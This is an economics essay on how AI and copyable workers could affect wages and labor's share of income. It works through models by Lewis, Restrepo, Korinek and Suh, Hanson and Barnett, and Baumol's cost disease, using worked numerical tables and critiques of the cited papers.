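These workers needed as much rest and learned as slowly as today's, yet better technology did not make them richer for long. So human biology alone cannot explain why wages have risen with productivity. The rise also required a change in how families responded to income. As countries industrialized, fertility fell, and people stopped turning higher wages into larger families. American fertility dropped from about 3.6 children per woman in 1960 to 1.62 in 2023, according to figures cited in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Wabenga Yango, 2026). Over the same period, EPI's measure of productivity rose to about 2.7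 times its starting level.

### Surplus labor and China's turning point

Labor supply can also be elastic without births, if employers can draw on a large pool of people elsewhere. The economist W. Arthur Lewis described this case in 1954. In his model, a poor country has a small industrial sector and a countryside with more people than its farms need. Factories can hire as many villagers as they want at a wage somewhat above what a villager lives on. Factory owners reinvest the profits and hire more people, and the wage stays flat until the surplus of workers runs out. After that moment, which economists call the Lewis turning point, factories have to compete for workers, and wages rise with productivity.

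In Lewis's economy, output per worker can grow for decades without raising the factory wage, whereas in Malthus's, wages and output per worker stagnate together. For example, imagine a Lewis economy of a hundred workers. Eighty farm, and each produces and consumes one unit. The other twenty work in factories, where each produces three units and earns 1.3. Output per worker is 1.4 and labor's share is 76 percent. If thirty farmers move to the factories and the factory wage stays at 1.3, output per worker rises 43 percent, to 2.0. Average labor income rises 8 percent, only because more people earn the factory wage, and labor's share falls to 57.5 percent.

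China is the largest recent test. In the 1990s its coastal factories hired tens of millions of migrants from the countryside, and their wages rose slowly. Around 2004 employers in the south began to report labor shortages, and migrants' pay started to rise quickly. Cai Fang, a demographer and economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, took this as the turning point. Xiaobo Zhang, Jin Yang and Shenglin Wang agreed in 2011. In surveys from Gansu, a poor inland province, they found that wages had been climbing since about 2003 even in the slack season, when farms need the fewest people. Those wages should not have risen if villages still had idle workers.

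Jane Golley and Xin Meng disputed this in the same year. They argued that the countryside still had many underemployed people, but that China's household registration system kept them from moving to the cities or staying long by limiting migrants' access to schools and health care there. Mitali Das and Papa N'Diaye of the International Monetary Fund put the turning point between 2020 and 2025. Both sides accept Lewis's mechanism but disagree about whether the countryside had run out of surplus workers or the state had kept them from leaving. Either would make workers scarce for a factory in Guangdong.

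### When AI lowers the labor share and when it lowers the wage

AI could add to the supply of labor without adding people. How this affects the wage depends on how closely AI resembles a worker. Wabenga Yango separates AI from other capital with the production function

Y = K^α [L^ρ + (φM)^ρ]^((1 − α)/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

K is ordinary capital such as buildings and vehicles, M is AI capital, φ is its productivity, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI. Let X stand for [L^ρ + (φM)^ρ]^(1/ρ), the total work that people and AI do together. If each input earns its marginal product, then

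labor share = (1 − α)(L/X)^ρ

wage = (1 − α) K^α X^(1/σ − α) L^(−1/σ).

More AI increases X, which lowers the labor share if ρ is positive (σ above 1) but lowers the wage only if 1/σ − α is negative (σ above 1/α). The 1/σ term reflects how much scarcer people become relative to AI, which raises their pay. The α term reflects crowding, which lowers it because more work has to share the same buildings and vehicles. If α is one third, the wage falls only when σ is above 3.

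In the table, ordinary capital and labor both stay at one unit, while the effective quantity of AI rises from one unit to four.

| σ between labor and AI | Output | Labor share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +37% | 33% → 53% | +119% |
| 2 | +72% | 33% → 22% | +14% |
| 3 | +76% | 33% → 19% | no change |
| 6 | +80% | 33% → 16% | −14% |
| Perfect substitutes | +84% | 33% → 13% | −26% |

When σ is 2, workers lose a third of their share of income and still earn 14 percent more. A country's labor share could therefore fall for years while pay rose, though more slowly than productivity. Ray and Mookherjee (2021) reach a similar result without any improvement in technology. In their model, capital accumulation alone can keep lowering the labor share while wages keep growing, even if firms in each sector find it hard to replace workers.

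Wabenga Yango sets σ at 2 and considers a value above 3 implausible. Surveys of the evidence put it at 0.4 to 0.6, and even economists who attribute the falling labor share to cheap capital estimate only about 1.3. But those estimates measure how easily firms replaced workers with capital of every kind, from trucks to buildings. As the paper acknowledges, direct estimates for AI are scarce. A truck cannot do most of what its driver does, so the existing estimates are of little help in predicting how easily firms could replace workers with a system that can do a whole job.

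The threshold at 1/α also depends on holding ordinary capital fixed. AI makes buildings and vehicles more valuable, so investors will build more of them. If they build until the return on ordinary capital falls back to its old level, crowding disappears and the wage grows in proportion to X^(1/σ). In the row where σ is 6, the wage then rises 16 percent instead of falling 14 percent. With perfect substitutes, the wage only returns to its original level. If part of K is land or another resource that nobody can build, some crowding is permanent. Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that wages under full automation could rise or fall, depending partly on how important natural resources are.

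Capital could take a long time to catch up. Robert Allen estimated that British output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose only 12 percent. He argued that the new technology had greatly increased the demand for capital, and that the country needed decades of high profits to pay for it. From 1840 to 1900, wages grew faster than output per worker. Gregory Clark's reconstruction of English prices suggests that wages began rising earlier, so the lag may have been shorter than Allen thought.

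### Would a lower labor share raise wages?

In *Resolving the automation paradox*, David Autor and B. N. Kausik argue that the labor share in rich countries is higher than the share that would maximize wages. They treat output per hour as a function of capital per hour of work (k) and the labor share. A lower share gives workers a smaller fraction of output, but the automation that lowers it may also raise output. They prove that the share at which these effects balance, and the wage is highest, depends only on k.

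They then fit a CES production function to data for the United States from 1954 to 2019 and for eleven other countries from 1995 onward. The estimated σ is 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the other countries combined. They find that the labor share exceeds the level that would maximize wages in all twelve countries. For the United States, they estimate that a 1 percent fall in the share raises the average wage by 2.4 percent. The share fell by about 0.1 percent a year over the period, so they attribute 16 percent of American wage growth to its fall.

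The theorem is correct, but the estimates depend on the units used to measure capital. This is easiest to see at σ = 1, where the logarithm of output per hour equals (1 − λ) ln k plus a constant. Lowering the labor share λ by one percentage point then changes output by about ln k percent. If capital k is $165 per hour worked, which is roughly what the American estimate implies, ln k is 5.1 and output rises about 5 percent. Measured in thousands of dollars, the same capital is 0.165 per hour, ln k is −1.8, and output falls. The paper's wage formula has the same problem. With capital in thousands of dollars and the same σ, a 1 percent fall in the American labor share lowers the wage by about 2 percent instead of raising it by 2.4 percent.

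A change of units cannot alter what machines produce, so the 2.4 percent does not measure what automation does to pay. Economists using CES functions often avoid this problem by expressing each input relative to a base year. In the base year, k is then 1 and ln k is zero, so the estimated gain in output vanishes and a 1 percent fall in the labor share lowers wages by 1 percent, as the identity implies when output per worker is fixed. To learn how much output rises when the labor share falls, economists would have to study particular technologies and how they affected costs.

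The answer also depends on why labor's share falls. Autor and Kausik assume competitive markets, and they acknowledge that if firms reduce the share by using market power, wages should fall with no offsetting gain in output. Automation and market power can look alike at the level of a single firm. Wages become a smaller part of revenue both when a retailer replaces cashiers with machines and when it buys its only rival and raises prices.

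## What happens to wages and the labor share if workers can be copied?

In the economies that Malthus and Lewis described, better technology did little to raise wages because births or migration kept adding workers, and copying could add them much faster.

### Hanson's copied minds

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, predicted that minds copied into computers would multiply quickly and that wages would fall, although total wealth would rise. His full formula for their wage, from an interview with Gizmodo, adds a third part to the costs of hardware and training:

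wage = cost of renting and running the hardware + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + extra pay to get two productive minds to compete for the job

The third part is needed because copying alone doesn't make the work cheap for customers. If one company controls every copy of a mind trained as a lawyer, it can charge almost as much as a human lawyer would. The price falls to cost only when another company has a comparable mind to copy.

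If hardware is cheap, Hanson expects wages far below what a human needs to survive. He thinks minimum wage laws could keep wages up, but places with these laws would be at a competitive disadvantage to places without them, and employers could evade the laws by using hidden copies. Most people would have to live on shares, bonds, real estate or patents. The formula does not specify whether copied minds own themselves or belong to someone else, but most of each wage would pay for hardware either way, so the income would go mainly to the owners of computers.

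### Output when compute can do any task

Restrepo's model does not require copied brains. It covers any technology that can turn compute into work. The amount of each kind of work done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the human labor on that task, Q is the compute on it, and α is the amount of compute it takes to replace one unit of human labor. Total output depends on the amounts of all the different kinds of work, and doubling every amount doubles output. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every task and that the total stock of compute grows without limit.

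Restrepo then separates bottleneck tasks from supplementary ones. Output cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work, and if the supply of that work does not expand, its price rises without limit. He suggests energy production, logistics and feeding people as examples. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, and without the price of that work rising very far. His examples include crafts, hospitality and the work of academic economists.

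Machines end up doing at least part of every bottleneck task. Suppose only people did one of these tasks. The number of people is fixed, so the amount of that work would be fixed too, while compute expanded everything else. The price of the work would rise until people cost more than the compute that could do it, and firms would start using compute. This pressure doesn't apply to supplementary tasks, so people may remain the only ones doing some of them.

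Once compute is doing some of every task, a person who does a unit of work frees α units of compute for use elsewhere. People therefore do best in whichever of their possible tasks would take the most compute to replace. Call that amount c. If every task is a bottleneck and there are H people with the same skills, output is

Y = A(Q + cH)

where Q is now the economy's whole stock of compute and A is the output from one more unit of it. The wage is A × c. With several kinds of skill, each has its own c and its own wage. People and compute now add to each other instead of multiplying, so more compute no longer makes a worker more valuable.

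For example, an economy might have 100 workers and two tasks, bookkeeping and plumbing, with output equal to the square root of the product of the two amounts. Every worker can do either job. Replacing a bookkeeper takes one unit of compute, and replacing a plumber takes four.

| Compute | Output | Wage | Labor share | Wage if machines can't do plumbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.50 |
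| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 400 | 200 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 350 | 1.00 | 29% | 1.58 |
| 10,000 | 2,600 | 1.00 | 4% | 5.00 |

Compute first takes over bookkeeping, and the bookkeepers become plumbers. As compute grows from 100 to 400, bookkeeping becomes plentiful while plumbers become scarce, and the wage doubles. At 400, a plumber costs as much as the four units of compute that could do the same work. Beyond that point, compute meets any extra demand for plumbing, so the wage stops rising.

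This limit also applies to supplementary work. People who do it earn less than A × c, because firms would switch to compute at any higher wage. Restrepo explains that firms leave such work to people only because enough people already do it to keep it cheap.

### How low the labor share could go

In this model, workers' share of income cannot exceed their share of the economy's total capacity for work, measured in compute:

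labor share ≤ cH ÷ (Q + cH)

Restrepo gauges the scale using estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second. At 10^16 each, 8 billion people together perform 8 × 10^25 operations per second.

His figure of 10^21 operations per second for the world's computers is now far too low. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million Nvidia H100s were running at the end of 2025. New capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). If the total has grown at the same rate, it is now about 40 million. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports figures for July that imply 44 million, although some of the data centers counted were still under construction. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates an H100 at 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second at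 8-bit precision, so 40 million of them can perform about 8 × 10^22.

| Stock of compute (operations per second) | Compared with late 2026 | Highest possible labor share |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 (Restrepo's figure) | 1/80 | 99.999% |
| 8 × 10^22 (late 2026) | 1 | 99.9% |
| 8 × 10^25 | 1,000 times | 50% |
| 10^27 | 12,500 times | 7.4% |
| 10^30 | 12.5 million times | 0.008% |

Restrepo also cites a long-run estimate of 10^54, at which labor's share would be zero for any practical purpose.

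At today's stock of compute, the limit has no effect, since labor's actual share is already far below 99.9 percent. But if compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will match 8 billion brains in about seven and a half years, and the limit will fall to 10 percent about two and a half years after that. If a brain performs 10^18 operations per second, both dates come five years later.

The brain is only a rough stand-in for c. A pocket calculator does arithmetic with a tiny fraction of the computation a brain uses, and a robot might need more computation than a brain to fold laundry. Someone who works 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year also does less than a quarter of the work a machine of equal speed could do, which would bring the dates forward. The limit applies only once machines can do every bottleneck task.

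### The no-AGI zone

The labor share collapses in Restrepo's model, but total wages never fall below what people earned before AI. He proves this with an imagined "no-AGI zone" where some people go on working the old way. In the example with bookkeepers and plumbers, ten workers in such a zone would produce 5 units of output, as they did before there was any compute. If they stay in an economy with 1,000 units of compute, they add 10 units and earn 10. If the wage outside the zone were below 0.50 per worker, moving them there would raise total output, but a competitive economy already allocates workers to maximize output.

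The proof covers only total wages. People whose skills take little compute to replace could still earn less than before, while others earn more.

It also compares full automation with no automation. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point out that today's workers are starting from partial automation, and that moving to full automation might well hurt them. In the last column of the bookkeeping example, machines learn plumbing only when the stock of compute has already reached 1,000. The wage then drops at once from 1.58 to 1.00, though that is still twice the original wage.

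Restrepo finds the same kind of drop in his analysis of the transition. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, wages for each group of workers fall suddenly when machines become able to do the last of that group's tasks. If the algorithms exist but compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise smoothly to their final level.

The no-AGI zone argument fails if people need something scarce besides compute. Workers in the zone need land and energy to live and grow food, and they would be bidding against data centers for both. Suppose landowners in the example receive a tenth of income and the amount of land is fixed. The wage before AI is then 0.45. It rises to 0.78 when compute reaches 400, but falls to 0.61 at 10,000 and drops below 0.45 when compute passes about 204,000, roughly 500 times the compute equivalent of the whole workforce. By then,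 landowners' income has grown from 5 to about 2,560.

Restrepo concedes the point but expects the damage to be limited, because AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that the total of wages and land rents would still rise, and that people own land just as they own their labor. But not everyone owns land, and a tenant whose wage has halved gains nothing from higher rents. Thompson and colleagues make a similar objection about materials such as rare earth minerals. They argue that Restrepo's results require AI to replace scarce materials, space and energy as well as workers.

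### Below subsistence

Barnett (2025) bases the argument of *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* on scarcity, and thinks the scarce input in the short run could be ordinary capital, such as railroads and factories. The world's supply of compute doubles every few years, but doubling the American railroad network would be a huge task. If AI workers multiplied faster than ordinary capital, each worker would have less capital to work with, and human pay would fall.

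Barnett considers this version of the argument incomplete, because AI workers could also build infrastructure and do research, which he thinks could raise wages for many years. But he expects technology to eventually reach physical limits. If productivity grew 1 percent a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10^129, a factor larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, land and energy will still be scarce, and each additional AI worker will lower wages a little further.

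In Malthus's world, wages below subsistence killed people, and the smaller workforce pushed wages back up. AI workers that can do everything people do would remove that floor. The wage could fall to the cost of the energy an AI system uses, while land that might have fed a person goes to solar panels and computers. Barnett guesses there is about a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below human subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. People could still live well on dividends, government payments or charity if that happened.

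The usual reply is comparative advantage, the principle David Ricardo used to explain trade between countries. Suppose that in one hour an AI system can translate 100 pages or cook 10 meals, while a person can translate one page or cook one meal. The AI is better at both, but in the time it takes to cook a meal it could translate 10 pages, while the person could translate only one page in the time they take to cook a meal. Output is highest if the person cooks, so there is still a job for the person.

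Comparative advantage can keep a human cook in full-time work, but it doesn't keep the cook's wage high. If an hour of the AI's time costs $1 and it can cook a meal in six minutes, nobody will pay the human more than 10 cents to cook the same meal. A cook who makes one meal an hour then earns at most 10 cents an hour.

If a company can run another copy of an AI system for $1 an hour, an hour of AI time is worth only about $1. People who use the comparative advantage argument often assume that AI time will be too valuable to spend on cooking, which may be true while AI systems are scarce. Restrepo adds that Ricardo's principle does not require both sides to specialize. When one trading partner is much larger than the other, the larger one makes both goods, and its costs determine their prices.

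Comparative advantage guarantees that trade leaves each side at least as well off as it would be on its own. A country that stops trading still has its land, and so does a farmer who refuses to deal with AI companies. Someone who owns nothing but the ability to work has much less to fall back on, so the guarantee, like the no-AGI zone, does little for the people who would need it most.

### Wages that rise before they fall

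In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how wages change as machines become able to do increasingly complex tasks. At any given time, machines can do all tasks up to some level of complexity, and a unit of capital does as much as one worker on any of those tasks. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 in most of the simulations.

Applying their formulas to an economy with four units of capital for each worker gives the following:

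| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 55% | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| 80% or more | 5.0 | 1.0 |

At first, automation puts plentiful capital to work on more tasks. Output rises, and so does demand for the tasks that only people can do, which raises wages. Later, wages fall as people crowd into the remaining tasks. Once machines can do 80 percent of tasks, some workers would do just as well at tasks that machines already perform, so a person earns the same as a unit of capital and the wage gains are gone. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* had earlier described the same rise and fall, with computers first making workers more productive and later replacing them.

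The tipping point comes later when there is more capital. With four units per worker, it comes when machines can do four fifths of tasks, and with nine units, when they can do nine tenths. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, capital can eventually grow by 18 percent a year. If the fraction of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 9 percent a year, faster automation means faster wage growth. At 1 percent, their business-as-usual scenario, wages grow by 2 percent a year. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages still grow, but more slowly the faster automation goes. Above 18 percent, investment can't keep up, and wages collapse and then stagnate.

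When automation runs between 9 and 18 percent, wages rise steadily but output grows faster, so labor's share of output must approach zero. In stating this result, Korinek and Suh give the limit as one, which contradicts their own growth rates.

A fixed input such as land or minerals makes the outcome worse for workers. When Korinek and Suh add one that receives 10 percent of income to the business-as-usual case, wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years labor is no longer scarcer than capital. This happens even though machines never do every task, because the fixed input eventually makes further investment unprofitable. Automated research could have the opposite effect. In another version of the model, without the fixed input, it makes wages grow ever faster. Korinek and Suh expect both forces to matter but do not model them together.

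### Tasks that machines never learn

Some economists doubt that machines will be able to do every task, especially physical ones. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) starts from the observation that seeing, walking and handling objects come easily to people but take machines a great deal of computation. It modifies Restrepo's model so that at least one essential physical task has an infinite α, which means that no amount of compute can replace the worker. In the Cobb-Douglas case, labor then keeps a constant share of income however much compute there is. In the bookkeeping example, if machines can't do plumbing, the labor share stays at 50 percent and the wage reaches 5.00 when compute reaches 10,000.

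Restrepo already lets the cost of automation differ between tasks, although Bara presents this as his own departure from Restrepo's model. Bara's result differs because he allows the cost to be infinite. A finite cost, however large, delays the fall in labor's share but doesn't prevent it.

Bara illustrates the delay with an example in which machines take over mental work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92. The 92-year figure comes from a mistake in units. He cites a world computing capacity of about 10^22 operations per second but enters it as 10^22 per year, which is too low by a factor of about 30 million. If only this error is corrected, machines could do the physical work after about six years.

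An infinite cost is also hard to justify on technical grounds. Human brains and muscles do physical work with finite resources, so a machine doing the same work would presumably need only finite resources too. A permanent human monopoly seems more likely to come from law, or from customers who want a person to do the work. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle is part of what spectators pay to see.

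Even a permanent human monopoly on some tasks protects labor's share only if the economy can't grow without those tasks. Thompson and colleagues show that Restrepo's results may hold even if machines can't do everything. Output can grow without limit if machines can do enough tasks to sustain growth and customers are willing to substitute those for the tasks that only people can do. People would then keep their tasks, but the value of their work would stop rising while the rest of the economy kept growing.

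They also question the assumption that doubling every kind of work doubles what people get out of the economy. As people become richer, they spend a larger share of their income on health care, education and entertainment. This shift could change which tasks are bottlenecks, but Restrepo's model does not account for it.

### Two old rules in conflict

Steven Byrnes argues in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025) that two well-supported economic principles lead to opposite predictions about the price of AI labor. The first is that there is no fixed "lump of labor". When a population grows, people find new productive things to do, and wages don't fall in the long run. If this also applies to AI systems that can start companies and learn new skills, their labor will stay valuable, and so will human labor.

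The other principle is that manufactured goods get cheaper as producers make more of them, because factories expand and designs improve. AI labor consists of chips, electricity and robots, so it should become cheap, and people would have to compete with it. Byrnes guesses that the computing for a highly capable AI worker would cost well under 10 cents an hour.

Byrnes thinks the price at any moment depends on whether new uses for AI labor or new hardware appear faster. A high price gives manufacturers a reason to build more, and a low price gives entrepreneurs a reason to find new uses. If both principles keep holding, each expansion sets off another, and Byrnes concludes that the economy would grow by much more than 100 percent a year. That violates a third principle, that economies don't grow that fast.

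In Korinek and Suh's model, the two principles coexist with slower growth. Under full automation, each extra machine worker adds as much to output as the one before, so there is no lump of labor. Growth settles at 18 percent a year because a machine worker always costs the same to build. Byrnes's explosion would require machine workers to become steadily cheaper to build while remaining just as productive.

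One reader replied to Byrnes that prices are only "high" or "low" relative to other prices. If wages fall by 90 percent while the price of manufactured goods falls by 95 percent, a worker can buy twice as many manufactured goods. This is a fair point about phones and clothes, but it applies less to food and housing because they need land.

### How elastic AI labor is today

These models mostly take the growth of compute as given, and Thompson and colleagues criticize Restrepo for it. They note that microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year in 1994–2004 but by only 8 percent a year in 2008–2013. If chips and algorithms stop improving, more compute will require proportionally more spending, and machines might stay too expensive for many jobs. They cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper for decades in many tasks that computer vision can already do, even if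 the cost of automation halved every year.

They also doubted that more compute would help much with some kinds of reasoning. Their example was ARC-AGI-2, a test of applying unfamiliar rules. In August 2025, the best AI score was 16 percent and the human average was 62 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8 percent, according to ARC Prize (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026).

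Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that American spending on AI compute rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, and that the amount of computing it bought grew almost tenfold. These figures imply that the average cost of an hour of H100-equivalent computing fell from about $3.90 to $2.30.

Better software has reduced the cost of AI work much further. Korinek and McKelvey tracked the cheapest available model at each level of performance and found that the price of a given amount of text fell by about 97 percent a year. Because models now write longer answers, Korinek and McKelvey put the effective fall at 94 percent. Adjusted for quality, AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent a year in both 2024 and 2025, but they warn that the adjustment relies on benchmark scores, which may not track economic value. For example, a company that uses AI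 to answer customers' emails does not get twenty times as much value from it each year.

Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, even though that capacity is also growing quickly. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew almost twice as much as raw computing power did.

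Korinek and McKelvey assume that the rent for each type of chip stays constant, so their figures can't show whether a shortage has raised rents. The fall to $2.30 comes entirely from newer chips that do more computing per dollar. Korinek and Suh expect chips and chip factories to be bottlenecks in the short term, and compute to earn very high returns until supply catches up. They expect those returns eventually to fall to the level of other investments, because companies can build more chips and factories.

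The current price of compute also roughly indicates the wage cap in Restrepo's model. If replacing a person takes 10^16 operations per second, the work would need about five H100s, which would cost around $12 an hour at the 2025 average price. At 10^18 it would cost almost $1,200 an hour, and at 10^14 about 12 cents, close to Byrnes's guess. The cap is therefore extremely uncertain, even for work that machines can already do.

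Today's chips could not replace many people at these prices. At 10^16 operations per second per person, 40 million H100s match the computing power of 8 million people. Running day and night, they could do the work of about 35 million full-time employees, or about 1 percent of the world's workforce. Companies trying to replace many more workers would bid up chip rents long before they succeeded. Each extra dollar an hour in H100 rent would raise the wage cap by about five dollars, so a chip shortage would protect workers' pay while it lasted.

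## Does Baumol's cost disease need human workers?

The bottleneck tasks in Restrepo's model generalize an idea that William Baumol developed in the 1960s while studying why theaters and orchestras were always short of money. Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, used the example of a half-hour horn quintet, which takes two and a half hours of labor, half an hour from each of five players. It took just as much labor in 1826, but factories have since needed less and less labor to make a shirt or a clock. Baumol and Bowen (1966), in *Performing Arts*, put productivity growth in the whole economy at roughly 2 percent a year. They saw little chance of matching that on stage, because the performer's labor is itself the product.

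### A quartet and a car factory

Suppose output per hour grows 2 percent a year in car making and not at all in music, and both industries use only labor. Musicians could take jobs making cars, so both industries have to pay the same hourly wage, w. If a worker makes a cars per hour, a car costs w/a and a concert costs 2w. The price of a concert in cars is therefore

2w ÷ (w/a) = 2a.

Since a, labor productivity in car making, grows 2 percent a year, the price of a concert relative to a car is 2.7 times as high after 50 years (1.02^50 = 2.69). The wage cancels out of this ratio, so the increase happens whether or not wages rise.

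Concerts remain as affordable as they were 50 years earlier, because an hour's pay buys as much live music. The same hour's pay buys 2.7 times as many cars. But a concert hall's costs rise with wages, and unlike a car factory, the hall has no productivity gains to offset them.

What happens to spending depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between music and cars:

spending on music ÷ spending on cars = c × (price of music ÷ price of cars)^(1 − σ)

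where c reflects tastes. If σ is below 1, the exponent is positive, and customers spend a growing share of their money on music as its relative price rises. The table starts from an economy that spends half its income on each. Productivity growth for the whole economy is the average of the two industries' rates, weighted by spending, so it begins at 1 percent.

| σ | Music's share of spending after 50 years | Productivity growth after 50 years |
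|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 0.54% |
| 0.3 | 67% | 0.67% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.76% |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00% |
| 2 | 27% | 1.46% |

For any σ below 1, music's share eventually approaches 100 percent and growth approaches zero. The first row shows the case Baumol examined, where people keep consuming music and cars in the same proportions.

### Which premises are about people?

The argument has three premises:

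- The slow industry needs a fixed amount of labor time per unit.
- Workers can move between industries.
- Customers don't cut back much when the price rises.

Labor time is fixed partly because workers' hands and voices are no faster than their great-grandparents' were, and partly because audiences want to hear a slow movement played slowly. Baumol thought this varied among industries only in degree. He pointed out that the jet airplane had raised even a professor's output per hour by shortening trips out of New York.

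Workers can change industries because humans are versatile. Someone who can learn the viola can usually learn to assemble gearboxes. Most machines can't switch tasks this way. A better loom doesn't raise the cost of a piano, because a piano can't be used to weave.

The premise about demand concerns customers. A patient who needs an operation won't accept televisions instead, whether a human surgeon or a robot operates.

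None of the premises requires that workers be impossible to copy. In Lewis's economy, where factories can hire any number of villagers at a constant wage, haircuts would still become more expensive relative to factory goods. But the limit on copying affects the barber's income, because the barber's real wage rises along with productivity elsewhere only if labor is scarce. Otherwise, the barber stays poor and haircuts stay cheap in absolute terms.

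### Fifty years of industry data

In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus tested the model on American industries from 1948 to 2001. When one industry's productivity grew a percentage point less than another's, its prices typically rose about a point more. Customers therefore got most of the benefit of productivity growth, through lower prices.

The slow industries' real output fell relative to the rest of the economy, which contradicts Baumol's assumption of fixed proportions. Their share of spending rose, but only weakly. Both findings fit an elasticity of substitution (σ) somewhat below 1. But people also spend a larger share of their money on health care and education as they grow richer, whatever happens to prices, so this evidence doesn't isolate the effect of prices.

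Nordhaus (2002) split productivity growth into two parts. The "pure productivity effect" is the growth the economy would have had if every industry had kept its original share of spending, and the "Baumol effect" is the change in growth caused by shifts in those shares. In the σ = 0.5 row of the table above, the pure effect is 1 percent and the Baumol effect is −0.24 points. Nordhaus found that the shift toward slow industries reduced US productivity growth by roughly half a point a year over the second half of the twentieth century.

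It is less clear whether the drag will continue. Nicholas Oulton pointed out in 2001 that many slow industries sell to other businesses instead of consumers. Suppose a carmaker's own productivity grows 2 percent a year, its accountants' grows 1 percent, and accounting makes up 10 percent of the cost of a car. Cars then get cheaper by about 2.1 percent a year relative to wages. If accounting grows to 30 percent of the cost, the figure rises to 2.3 percent. Growth goes up even though spending has moved to the slower industry, because each car now benefits more from the accountants' progress. The argument only holds if the slow industry improves at least a little, so it wouldn't apply to string quartets.

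Georg Duernecker, Berthold Herrendorf and Ákos Valentinyi expect Baumol's cost disease to slow growth much less in the future than it has in the past. Productivity has grown rapidly in some services, such as telecommunications, and customers seem fairly willing to use these in place of services where it has grown slowly. Measurement problems make all such forecasts less certain, as *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* discusses. For example, if a hospital does the same number of operations but more patients survive, statisticians may record no productivity growth.

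### Replacing the musician

Copying alone doesn't end the cost disease, even if copyable workers can do both jobs. Tutoring is a clearer example here than music, because listeners may prefer human performers. Suppose one AI system tutors and another, running on the same type of chip, designs cars. If a lesson always takes an hour of chip time while a design takes less every year, lessons become more expensive relative to designs, just as before. The chip's rent cancels out of the relative price, as the wage did.

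Faster productivity growth in tutoring would end Baumol's cost disease there. A human teacher in 2026 can't give many more good lessons per day than one in 1926, but AI developers have been cutting the cost of a given level of performance by more than 90 percent a year. If that continued and AI tutors were good enough, lessons would get cheaper much faster than cars. Productivity would then be growing more slowly in carmaking, and cars would take up a growing share of spending.

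The cost disease therefore persists even when its human cause disappears. As long as tasks are complements and progress is uneven, spending shifts toward whatever improves most slowly. In Baumol's day that was usually a person's time, so the rising cost was paid as wages, but the mechanism doesn't guarantee that workers will keep receiving that money.

Computing shows the same effect, but here machines are the fast-improving input. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, although its user isn't 100 million times as productive. If computing power could easily replace everything else, it should have come to dominate the economy. Instead, the share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, and has since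 fallen to 3.0 percent because computers got cheaper faster than firms found uses for them.

The fall in computing's share supports a σ below 1, though not any particular value. If computing had become ten times cheaper relative to everything else since 2000, and people had kept using it for the same things, a σ of 0.3 would have cut its share from 4.3 percent to about 0.9 percent. The actual decline was much smaller, probably because computers also took over more tasks, although a higher σ could explain it too. The figures predate most of the boom in AI spending. American spending on AI compute was around 0.7 percent of GDP in 2025. If computing's share starts to rise and keeps rising after the current rush to build data centers, that would suggest computers are taking over tasks faster than they are getting cheaper.

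### Making some tasks free

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out how much an economy gains if machines become infinitely good at some of its tasks. If those tasks currently account for a fraction s of all costs, and the output of the other tasks doesn't change, output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software is about 2 percent of the American economy. Labor receives about two thirds of income, and if half of that pays for cognitive work, cognitive work is one third of the economy. The last column covers the case where everything becomes free except one input that earns 5 percent of income.

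| σ | Free software | Free cognitive work | Everything free except 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.50 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.38 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) cites the resulting 19 percent gain from cognitive work as a reason to expect AI to have only a modest effect on growth for a decade or two.

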